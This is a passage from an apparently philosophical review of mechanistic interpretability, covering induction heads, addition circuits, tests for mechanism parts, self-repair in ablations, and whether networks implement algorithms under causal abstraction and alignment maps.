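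These results count against the idea that autoencoders divide activations arbitrarily. They don't yet show that the atoms are final, because Peng and colleagues used the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true atoms when they broke down the smaller ones. They also suggest testing the theory on the residual stream but have not done so.

The theorem also doesn't resolve the elephant example. When a text mentions one animal at a time, the animal dictionary uses one of its 1,000 directions, while the attribute dictionary uses all 50 of its own. Because the attribute dictionary uses far more than twice as many directions, both dictionaries are consistent with the theorem, but only the animals qualify as atoms under it. The imaginary network also uses the attributes, so an efficient description of the activations may leave out features that the network's circuits depend on.

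Critics of the search for a complete catalogue of features argue that a network could have features that make sense only as steps in a computation. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions, and asking what that variable stands for in the input would not explain it. They also note that a catalogue can always become more detailed, until it has one entry for every text in the training data, without explaining any better how the network works. Some propose finding the circuits first and then identifying features by what those circuits respond to.

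Bhalla and colleagues object for a different reason. They think the basic units should be geometric shapes, with directions as the special case of a straight line. Peng and colleagues reply that a small set of ordinary features can produce curved shapes if the features tend to be active together, giving dates and colours as examples. For the days of the week, the interventions support treating the plane as the unit, since the models' answers followed the point's position around the circle. A direction may be enough for contents that vary along only one dimension.

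Composition doesn't require basic units. A muscle's cells compose its strength although they have parts of their own, so the Einstein direction could be part of a circuit even if it splits into smaller directions. It matters more whether researchers would still find the part with a different seed or a larger dictionary. Stable directions and recurring subspaces meet that standard much better than a direction that appears in a single run. Even then, researchers can't tell from the dictionary alone whether a circuit responds to the elephant or only to its size.

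## How the components of a circuit relate to what the circuit does

Researchers trace activity from one component to the next, and change it along the way, to find out what a circuit responds to. They have done this in some detail for a circuit that continues repeated text and for one that adds two-digit numbers.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

One of the first circuits researchers worked out in language models consists of two attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text begins with the made-up name "Zorb Plim", and "Zorb" appears again forty tokens later. At "Plim", the first head records that the previous token was "Zorb". At the later "Zorb", the second head finds that record and copies "Plim", which makes "Plim" a likely next token.

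The first head records the previous token whether or not a later head uses the record. It doesn't compare or predict anything. The second head does two jobs, matching and copying, which Olsson and colleagues treat as separable. The matching part uses the record of what came before "Plim", not "Plim" itself, while the copying part uses only the identity of the token "Plim". The second head therefore has parts of its own, neither of which continues a pattern.

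The organisation adds a connection between the heads. The second head's matching part takes its input from the region of activation space where the first head adds its record. If the record were elsewhere, the first head would work as before, but the second would have nothing to match.

Olsson and colleagues also trained models with a changed design, in which the information used for matching at each token already included some from the previous token, which the first head normally supplies. In these models, the heads and the ability to use earlier text to predict later text shifted together to a different point in training. Recording the previous token is therefore a role that a head usually fills but that the network's basic design can fill instead.

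GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism that divides the work between heads differently. The earlier head matches the second "Zorb" to the first and copies the *position* of the first. The later head adds one to that position and attends to the token there, "Plim". Two pairs of heads can therefore have the same ability although their heads fill different roles, which is a case of multiple realization.

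A head can also do more than its role in one circuit suggests. In a 40-layer model, a head in layer 26 that copied repeated random tokens also helped sort lines of invented text into categories, with about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines. The step-by-step account of induction heads comes from small models, but for large models, the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational.

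### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, doesn't add the way children learn to at school. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the features that lead it to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and they found two paths that run side by side:

| | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
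| Contributes | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Leaves open | The exact sum | Everything except the last digit |

Neither path produces 95 alone, but together they rule out every other answer. The rough path doesn't need to be very accurate, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If it narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones to the tens, although Claude describes doing so when asked how it got the answer.

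The feature that responds to 6 and 9 doesn't really add either. It works like one entry in a memorised table, and a complete table for last digits would need 55 entries if the order of the digits doesn't matter. This explains the circuit's addition through parts that do something simpler, which is more informative than saying that the phone can add because it contains a chip that can add.

The same feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a table of astronomical observations where one observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume ends in 9, so the year of publication ends in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the prediction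 changed to 1998.

How the network uses a sum depends on other features. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. But features that represent a further step in the problem allow later parts of the network to use the 9 as an intermediate result, and the model answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 alone are not enough to tell whether the model will answer 9.

Both circuits are clear cases of composition, since their parts together fill a role that none fills alone. They differ in how the parts depend on each other. The second head can't work until the first has finished, whereas the two paths for addition run in parallel and each rules out answers that the other allows.

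### When one part seems to do a whole subtask

Some abilities may divide more neatly into parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it. The fourth broke this rule. A network could solve the task by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the results, or by learning a single template for the combination.

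To tell these apart, they searched each trained network for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" with the other weights in the searched layers set to zero. If the network handles the two subtasks separately, this subnetwork should detect "inside" well and "touching" poorly, and removing it from the full network should impair detection of "inside" while largely sparing "touching". If the network has only a template, performance on both subtasks should drop equally.

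The results mostly favoured separate subnetworks, both in the image networks and in a small language model that judged whether words agreed in number. But few networks divided perfectly. In a task that involved both whether shapes touched and how many there were, one image network seemed to detect touching in a small subnetwork but handle number more diffusely. Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, and three of their patterns of results did not differ significantly from the results in those networks. A search through enough weights can apparently find what looks like a specialised part even in an untrained network.

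Where the result holds up, the subnetwork resembles the chip in the phone, because we explain the whole network's sensitivity to "inside" by a part that has the same sensitivity. The ability to find the odd one out is still composed, because it requires both subnetworks. The method also requires researchers to name the subtasks in advance, so they could have used it to find a part of Claude that estimates sums only if they had thought to look for one.

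In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that a single neuron accounted for a large share of a model's performance on a task. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether short statements were true or false, then replaced the activity of one neuron in layer 18 with its activity on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. Changing this neuron alone removed 53% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. The neuron raises the scores of words such as "true" and "yes" and lowers the score of "false".

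This neuron computes its activity, a single number, from the vector that earlier layers have built up. Those layers must therefore already have related the statement to what the model has learned, and the neuron passes on their result rather than judging the statement.

### Craver's test for parts of a mechanism

Craver's test from 2007, called mutual manipulability, counts something as part of a mechanism if changing it changes the whole and changing the whole changes it. Both halves correspond to common experiments:

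| | On brains | On neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Change the part and observe the whole | Silence or stimulate cells and observe behaviour | Remove a head, or copy in its activity from another input, and observe the output |
| Change the whole and observe the part | Give someone a task and record from cells | Give the network repeated text and record where a head attends |

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by how the heads behaved on repeated random tokens. They also removed heads one at a time from their small models, in more than 50,000 trials.

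The first half of the test excludes mere correlates. Craver's example is blood flow in the brain, which increases during mental tasks. Preventing the increase doesn't prevent people from doing the tasks, so the increase is not part of the mechanism. Similarly, in the small network for comparing pairs, the difference between the first two hidden units varies with the input, but reversing it has no effect on the answer.

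The second half is more troublesome because Craver wanted interventions on the whole to affect the part only through the whole. Baumgartner and Casini explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025) that this is impossible, because the whole can't change unless some of its parts do. Whatever changes the whole must therefore also affect parts by a separate route. For example, the obvious way to get a language model to continue a pattern is to change the prompt, which affects the heads before the model has continued anything.

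In 2021 Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replaced the test with one that treats the activity of the whole as a process running from an input to an output. They count a part as belonging to the mechanism if three experiments succeed:

- Inhibiting the part during the process changes the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Starting the process in the usual way activates the part.

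The part's activity must also be of the same kind and fall in overlapping ranges across the experiments. This matters for networks because researchers can push a feature far beyond any level it reaches naturally. In Claude, for example, the features that lead it to decline questions about unfamiliar people had interesting effects only when researchers set them to rather high levels.

Baumgartner and Casini show that a part can pass all three experiments without carrying anything from input to output. Their example is abstract, but a head could behave the same way. Repeated text might activate the head only in prose, while the head affects the output only in computer code, where something else activates it. Experiments on prose would show that the input activates the head, and experiments on code would show that the head affects the output. But there is no text in which both happen. To rule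 out this possibility, researchers can hold the type of text fixed, block the other routes, and check whether a change in the input still reaches the output through this head.

They also object that the new test can't show that something isn't a part. Craver and his co-authors accept this, because some real parts fail the test. For example, either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one may change nothing.

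Baumgartner and Casini use the original problem to define the parts of a mechanism. In their theory, the parts form a smallest possible set such that nothing can change the activity of the whole without also changing something in the set. Both kidneys can qualify as parts, possibly as members of different sets.

This theory is hard to apply to a network because anything that changes a model's answer also changes the last vector before the output. If we identify an ability only by the model's answers, that vector is a sufficient set by itself, and the theory seems to exclude the attention heads. To include them, we would have to count how the network reaches the answer as part of the activity.

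### Whether the experiments show more than causes

*Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues that the 2021 test abandons composition altogether. If belonging to a mechanism just means lying causally between its input and output, the experiments are ordinary tests of causal steps. The paper examines classic experiments on nerve impulses and finds that they establish such steps and leave nothing for a separate relation between parts and wholes to explain. It still regards mechanistic explanation as successful, and credits that success to skilful investigation of causes at several scales.

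Baumgartner and Casini agree that the 2021 test finds only causes, but they conclude that philosophers still need a theory of composition, and a better one.

The argument seems right about what the experiments measure. When researchers remove the first induction head and the model stops continuing patterns, they learn that the head lies on a causal route from the prompt to the output. No further experiment would detect composition in addition to this causal role, but that doesn't mean composition is absent. Once we know that one head records, the other matches and copies, and this sequence produces the continuation, we know what makes up the continuation. Describing the sequence as a single activity of the network adds no new cause, and on Gillett's view it isn't supposed to add one.

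Gillett's objection on The Brains Blog, that a vital force tied to molecules would pass even the original test, is less of a worry for networks than it once was for living things. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers know a network's causal structure completely, down to individual parameters, so no unknown force can be at work between its layers. A more realistic problem arises when a language model sends its sums to a calculator program. The calculator lies causally between the question and the answer, and the 2021 test no longer requires a mechanism's parts to be located inside anything, so it could count the calculator as part of the mechanism for answering. That may be correct for the model and calculator together, but it doesn't make the calculator part of the network.

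### When other components compensate

Removing a component shows what it contributed only if the rest of the network behaves as it did before, and often it doesn't. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer raised the score of the original answer more than it had before. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in score at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. So if one of these layers normally adds 1 point to the score of "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 0.3.

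The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which other researchers had suggested as the cause. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

The 70% figure doesn't apply to single heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models while the models processed text like their training data. The models showed some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between heads and even between tokens. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

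Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to rescaling, which involves no replacement. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the transformer divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution becomes larger.

Self-repair can almost completely hide the importance of a group of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help produce "Mary", which normally scores 2.57 points higher than "John". Removing all three changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

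A backup head that has no effect until the main heads are removed can look like a head that does nothing in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect with and without the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows when the main heads are removed. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed the main heads but held the selected backups at their original activity, the model's performance dropped sharply, which shows that the backups had been compensating for the missing heads.

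"Backup" suggests a component that waits until something breaks, but Ahmad and colleagues think this is the wrong picture. They varied the activity of the most important neurons in small steps instead of simply removing them. They write the contribution of a later component to the correct verdict as

E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal from the important neurons. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it points to the opposite verdict. The number γ is fixed for each component, and "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral. Suppose "own" is 0.1 and γ is −0.4. In the intact model, the component contributes 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so it works against the correct verdict. It contributes 0.1 when the signal is neutral and 0.5 when the signal is reversed. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it appears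 to compensate for the changed signal.

They tested 81 components in four models. A reliable slope of this kind appeared in 68 of them, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's circuit for names also opposed it. In the true-or-false task, they attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda describe. Most of their evidence comes from this one task, so the rule may not hold for longer answers or other abilities.

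*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a result that partly fits this account. In the model Pythia-410M, removing ten information-retrieving heads one at a time gradually increased the response of the backup heads, and heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backups did not reproduce the backups' response. The backups must therefore react partly to changes elsewhere in the network, so a simple opposition between two components does not fully explain the result.

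Self-repair weakens the half of Craver's original (2007) test that checks whether changing a component changes the behavior of the whole. Removing a head may have little effect even if that head produces most of the result in the intact model, because other components can compensate. A completely dormant backup could fail both halves of the test, since it neither responds to the task nor affects the answer until something else is missing, and the test would then class it as irrelevant.

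McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original component or the one that compensates should be considered responsible for the output. The answer depends on which ability we want to explain. A hospital's emergency generator is part of what enables the hospital to operate during a power cut, even though it doesn't power today's operations. Similarly, a dormant head is part of how GPT-2 can still produce "Mary" after damage, but not part of how it produces "Mary" on an ordinary run. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many so-called backups also affect ordinary runs, by making the correct answer less likely.

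### Relevance, role and organisation

An experiment can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a component's causal relevance, its causal role and the organisation of the mechanism. A component is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and the organisation is how the operations depend on one another.

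Songbirds provide an example of the gap between relevance and role. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that receive input from this one, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Removing an attention head from a neural network can mislead in the opposite way, by understating the head's role, because the rest of the network may compensate at once.

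Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting what should change and what should stay the same. The experiment on the *Polymer* citation does this well. If the features look up last digits, replacing 6 and 9 with 9 and 9 should change the final 5 to an 8, because 9 + 9 is 18, and leave the rest of the year alone. The year changed from 1995 to 1998, as predicted. If the model had only become less sure of the year, the experiment would have shown that the features were relevant but not what they did.

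In the same study of Claude, suppressing the features for 6 and 9 had only a weak direct effect on the output, but a strong effect through later features that represent the sum. The lookup therefore mostly provides input to other parts of the circuit instead of producing the answer itself.

To discover how parts depend on each other, researchers often need to disturb them in combination. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half, its normal activity soon returned, but when they silenced the region in both halves, normal activity had not returned by the end of the wait. This suggests that each half can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing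 only one half.

Gong and colleagues use the same strategy when they remove the main heads and the backups together. A list of important heads could describe a sequence like the induction circuit, parallel paths like those for addition, or a main route with backups. Researchers can't tell these ways of composing an ability apart by removing one head at a time. Even after combined experiments, more than one circuit may fit the results equally well.

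## When a whole network counts as implementing an algorithm

If more than one circuit can fit the same experiments, more than one algorithm may too. Geiger and colleagues propose a general definition of what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They re-describe the network's activations in new coordinates, then group these coordinates and match each group to a variable of the algorithm, as in constructive abstraction. The network implements the algorithm if the matched interventions have the same effects on both.

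Researchers call the function that re-describes the activations an alignment map, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human values. The map has to be reversible because researchers change a coordinate in the new description and then convert the result back into activations. A rotation of a layer's axes is a simple example.

A network L implements an algorithm H if H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some map τ in a class C of admissible maps. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of C open, and most of the difficulties come from that choice.

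### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two circuits that compare pairs. In the original circuit, B1 and B2 represent whether the first and second pairs match, and the answer is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. In the shortcut circuit, D1 is the same as B1, but D2 computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D2. No variable in the shortcut circuit represents whether the second pair matches.

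We can still use D1 and D2 to work out whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the pairs are alike, the second pair must match too. In general, B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so a reversible map can turn D1 and D2 into B1 and B2.

The interventions are less natural. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is 0. Setting B1 to 0 in the original circuit makes both comparisons 0, which changes the answer to 1. Setting D1 to 0 in the shortcut circuit doesn't change the answer. To imitate the original intervention, we also have to give D2 a new rule that makes it 1 if the second pair differs. If we allow changes like this, the shortcut circuit implements the original algorithm.

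It is hard to see this as composition. D1 and D2 together determine whether the second pair matches, but they don't jointly play B2's role in the algorithm. B2 is supposed to combine with B1 to produce the answer, whereas D1 has no effect on the answer and D2 already is the answer.

Instantiation fits the definition better than composition does, as it did for the causal structure of the thirteen-unit network. Geiger and colleagues don't use the term "instantiation", however. Whether a network instantiates an algorithm's causal structure also depends on which maps we allow. It may implement the algorithm if we allow every reversible map but not if we allow only rotations.

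Composition matters when we ask how the network comes to have this causal structure. The grouped coordinates explain this only if each group plays the role of its variable when the network runs normally.

### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers have long asked when a physical system implements a computation. In an early answer, Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that a system does so if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond.

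This condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a simple machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four seconds. If we label the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the machine's sequence. Putnam later used this kind of argument against the idea that implementing a computation could explain having a mind, and John Searle argued that even a wall could count as running a word processor.

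The argument relies on two weaknesses in the proposal. Each state of the machine is a single label with no internal structure, and the mapping only has to fit what happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in state B.

In 1996 David Chalmers replied with a stricter account, in which a computational state is a list of components and each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in circumstances that don't actually occur. The rock fails because it has no separate parts that affect one another as the program requires. Causal abstraction makes similar demands and tests them with interventions.

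### A proof that almost any network fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that these stricter demands are not enough if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Any network then implements any algorithm for a task, in the sense that matters for experiments that copy states between runs, as long as five assumptions hold:

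- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, as we could with all strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
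- The network already gives the right answers.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it rarely fails in practice.

The proof puts the algorithm into the map. Suppose we want one coordinate to encode whether the first pair of objects matches. Each input has its own activation vector, so the vector determines the input, and the map can compute whether the pair matches and store the result in that coordinate. The other coordinates keep the information about the input.

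Suppose we copy "matches" into this coordinate from another run. The new value combined with the old remainder usually doesn't correspond to any activation vector that the network would produce by itself, so the map can convert the combination into any vector not already in use. The third assumption guarantees that some vectors lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. There are infinitely many of these vectors, so the map can assign a different one to each combination.

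For this match, the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output. The map supplies the algorithm's response to each intervention, like a table of answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting particular examples instead of a general pattern.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm even in such cases. They find it hard to see what more a causal explanation of a single behaviour of a single network could offer, since anyone with the map could use the algorithm's variables to control the network. But they think some true claims of implementation explain little. We usually want to know what a network will do on untried inputs, and a table of answers doesn't help us predict that.

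### How easily the maps were learnt

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone can find them. Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found finding them "strikingly difficult" and could not learn the maps even with multi-layered reversible neural networks. That is true of one algorithm in the experiments, but most of the results show that the maps can be learned.

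Sutter and colleagues first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to compare pairs, where each object was a list of four numbers. They then trained alignment maps and measured how often copying a coordinate between runs changed the answer as the algorithm predicted. They tried three algorithms:

| Algorithm | With rotations | With reversible neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each pair, then compare the results | Much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones | Nearly perfect in every layer |
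| Compare the first pair, then do the rest in one step | Much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Copy the first object, then do the rest in one step | About 50% | About 50% |

The last algorithm is the difficult case, since 50% is about what guessing would achieve. The map reached at most 55% even on its own 1.28 million training examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them. The map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function. The network had not lost the information, because no two inputs shared an activation vector, but some of the vectors were very close together. In the first layer, the closest vectors with the same answer were about 0.0006 apart, compared with 0.024 for those with different answers.

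Even an untrained network with random weights reached over 80% with the most complex map for the algorithm that compares both pairs.

Sutter and colleagues also tested four sizes of the Pythia language model. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet reversible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

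For the largest model, a complex map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The score for rotations followed the model's ability much more closely.

The map's error for one small model hardly changed for thousands of steps during training and then fell suddenly. The researchers also trained five other versions of the largest model from different random seeds. For one of these, they found no good map even though the model had learned the task. They attribute this failure to the training of the map, which they had little computing power to tune.

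The random models don't meet the theorem's last assumption because they don't give the right answers, so they don't implement the algorithm by Geiger and colleagues' definition. Copying a sentence's own state back into the same run changes nothing, and the model is still wrong. A perfect score is possible only because the test copies states between different sentences. Researchers therefore need to check a model's ordinary answers as well as its score.

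### Compatible algorithms and rival ones

Even when a network does its task well, more than one algorithm may match it. Sutter and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and others, who found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several of its subspaces.

Some of this is harmless. A network can be described as comparing both pairs or as comparing only the first, and these descriptions are compatible because the second just leaves out a variable. A network that implements the more detailed algorithm also implements the less detailed one, just as a scarlet door is also red.

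Other algorithms are rivals. Sutter and colleagues tested two for a task with three pairs of objects. If P, Q and R stand for a match in the first, second and third pairs, the correct answer is given by either of these formulas:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

The formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. An algorithm based on the first formula computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", whereas one based on the second computes "Q" and "P or R". Suppose no pair matches. Setting "P and Q" to true changes the first algorithm's output to yes, but setting "Q" to true leaves the second algorithm's output at no, because neither P nor R is true.

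The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. During training, they copied the activations of groups of neurons between runs and rewarded each network for responding as its chosen algorithm would, so they knew which algorithm each one used.

Using rotations as maps distinguished the two networks. The correct algorithm matched almost perfectly, while its rival reached only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With reversible neural networks as maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results for random models, because these networks did the task almost perfectly, so checking their ordinary answers would not have revealed a problem.

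### How a linear map can create a false variable

Rotations did well in that experiment, but allowing only linear maps, which compute each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old ones, is not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these maps can also mislead.

They start with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The model behaves exactly as before, and gender does not affect whether it writes "is" or "are". An alignment map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

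We can see how with some simple numbers. Suppose the extra neuron is at −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The verb depends on a separate direction, where a negative reading gives "is" and a positive one gives "are". Both nouns are singular, so both have a reading of −1 there. A linear map that copies one coordinate from the "woman" run into the "man" run changes the state as follows:

new state = man + (r · (woman − man)) × w

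Here the map reads the difference between the two runs along direction r and writes the change along direction w. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A rotation must use the same direction for both, but other linear maps can use different directions as long as r · w = 1.

With r = [1, 0] and w = [1, 2], the map reads only gender but also writes to the verb direction. The difference in gender is 2, so it adds [2, 4]:

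| State | Gender neuron | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | −1 | −1 | is |
| "Woman" | 1 | −1 | is |
| "Man" after copying with a rotation of 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | On the boundary |
| "Man" after copying with the linear map | 1 | 3 | are |

The rotation narrowly fails in this example, but it would succeed if the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3, because the verb reading would then rise from −1 to 2.

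Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that steers the output, although the model doesn't connect them. They prove that a suitable linear map exists if the two classes of input are far enough apart along the first direction and vary little enough within each class. Their proof for rotations requires a larger separation, as in the example.

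The parasite feature resembles the problem that Baumgartner and Casini found in tests for the parts of a mechanism. Changing the subject's gender changes the copied coordinate, and changing the coordinate changes the verb, but changing the gender doesn't change the verb. The gender neuron therefore doesn't help compose the model's ability to make verbs agree.

In this case, checking ordinary answers is enough to show that the model doesn't implement the rule that female subjects take plural verbs, because the unaltered model writes "the woman is".

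### Parasites in real models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested real models with a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. They trained this transformation on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb in the model Pythia-1B, and it had a strong effect on pairs not used in training.

In Qwen2-1.5B, the map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold in the best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did slightly better, at about 13-fold compared with 12-fold for the map. Rotations may therefore find parasites too, though the researchers did not investigate this further.

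The other main experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis was plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and other researchers had suggested that it might have a variable for carrying a 1. There is a 1 to carry in 27 + 64, because the last digits add up to more than 9, but not in 18 + 11. If the model has this variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

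The success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the variable. The same type of map was also trained to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, depending on whether there was a 1 to carry, and every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Yet no sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when there is a 1 to carry.

Two further results support this conclusion. In the plane that the map had found, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer. For the genuine feature that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, each input already lay in the region that produced its verb form.

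The researchers also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random plane, and self-repair could be hiding a larger role. The model may represent carrying somewhere else, but the experiments give little reason to think it does so in this plane.

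### Whether linear maps are enough

There are still reasons to restrict alignment maps to linear ones. Later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction, because they first take weighted sums. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable encoded non-linearly.

Smaller networks sometimes use non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of a vector indicated the symbol, and the vector's order of magnitude indicated the symbol's position in the list. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss such a variable, and the parasite experiments show that they could also find variables that aren't there.

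Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the scores for rotations followed the Pythia model's ability during training, but they admit they can't argue for this intuition formally. They recommend choosing the type of map case by case, based on how the network is likely to encode the information.

### Whether prediction on new inputs is enough

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on prediction. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If the child really uses the algorithm with two separate comparisons, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the algorithm at best described how the child handles shapes and faces.

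This type of test exposes the false matches in random language models. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even complex maps no longer worked on the random version of the largest Pythia model. On the trained version, complex maps still worked perfectly and rotations worked reasonably well.

But parasite features can survive such a test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. When every noun and adjective was new, the map still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the alternative.

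The map worked on new words because the model distinguishes food from entertainment in general and has a direction that changes its answer about sentiment. The map is wrong only about the connection between the two. To detect this error, researchers have to predict how the model behaves without intervention. If the topic controlled the sentiment, replacing "concert" with "breakfast" in an ordinary sentence should reverse the answer.

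The carrying variable is harder to test this way because its prediction about ordinary sums is correct. Llama adds correctly whether it uses this variable or some other method. So researchers need experiments, like the attempt to change the answer by 7, that test whether the map would succeed just as well with a false hypothesis.

### Whether the shortest description is the right one

Another remedy is to prefer the shortest description that fits the network, counting the alignment map as part of the description. A map that works like a table of answers would make that description very long, since it needs a separate entry for each combination of states.

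Geiger and colleagues give a reason to expect short descriptions to predict well. Both people and neural networks seem to learn in ways that favour compact solutions, so a simple algorithm for a task may resemble what the network has learned. But shortness is hard to balance against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who trained probes faced the same problem. Those researchers tried limiting a probe's capacity to memorise and measuring the length of the description it provided, but they never settled the problem.

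Whether this remedy excludes parasites depends on what the description has to cover. If it only has to predict the results of copying one coordinate, a parasite can be described briefly, because the map needs only a direction to read and one to write. If it also has to cover the model's ordinary behaviour, the gender neuron in the thought experiment makes the description longer without improving any prediction about the verb. Researchers would still have to decide which interventions matter, since a description that leaves out the neuron can't predict what happens when someone copies the combined coordinate.

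### Whether there has to be one right decomposition

Williams and colleagues take the more relaxed view that no single way of dividing up a network is privileged. This fits well with Geiger and colleagues' claim that whether an explanation is good depends on what people want to know. For example, predicting a network's answers may require only the algorithm, but repairing the network requires knowing which neurons carry each variable.

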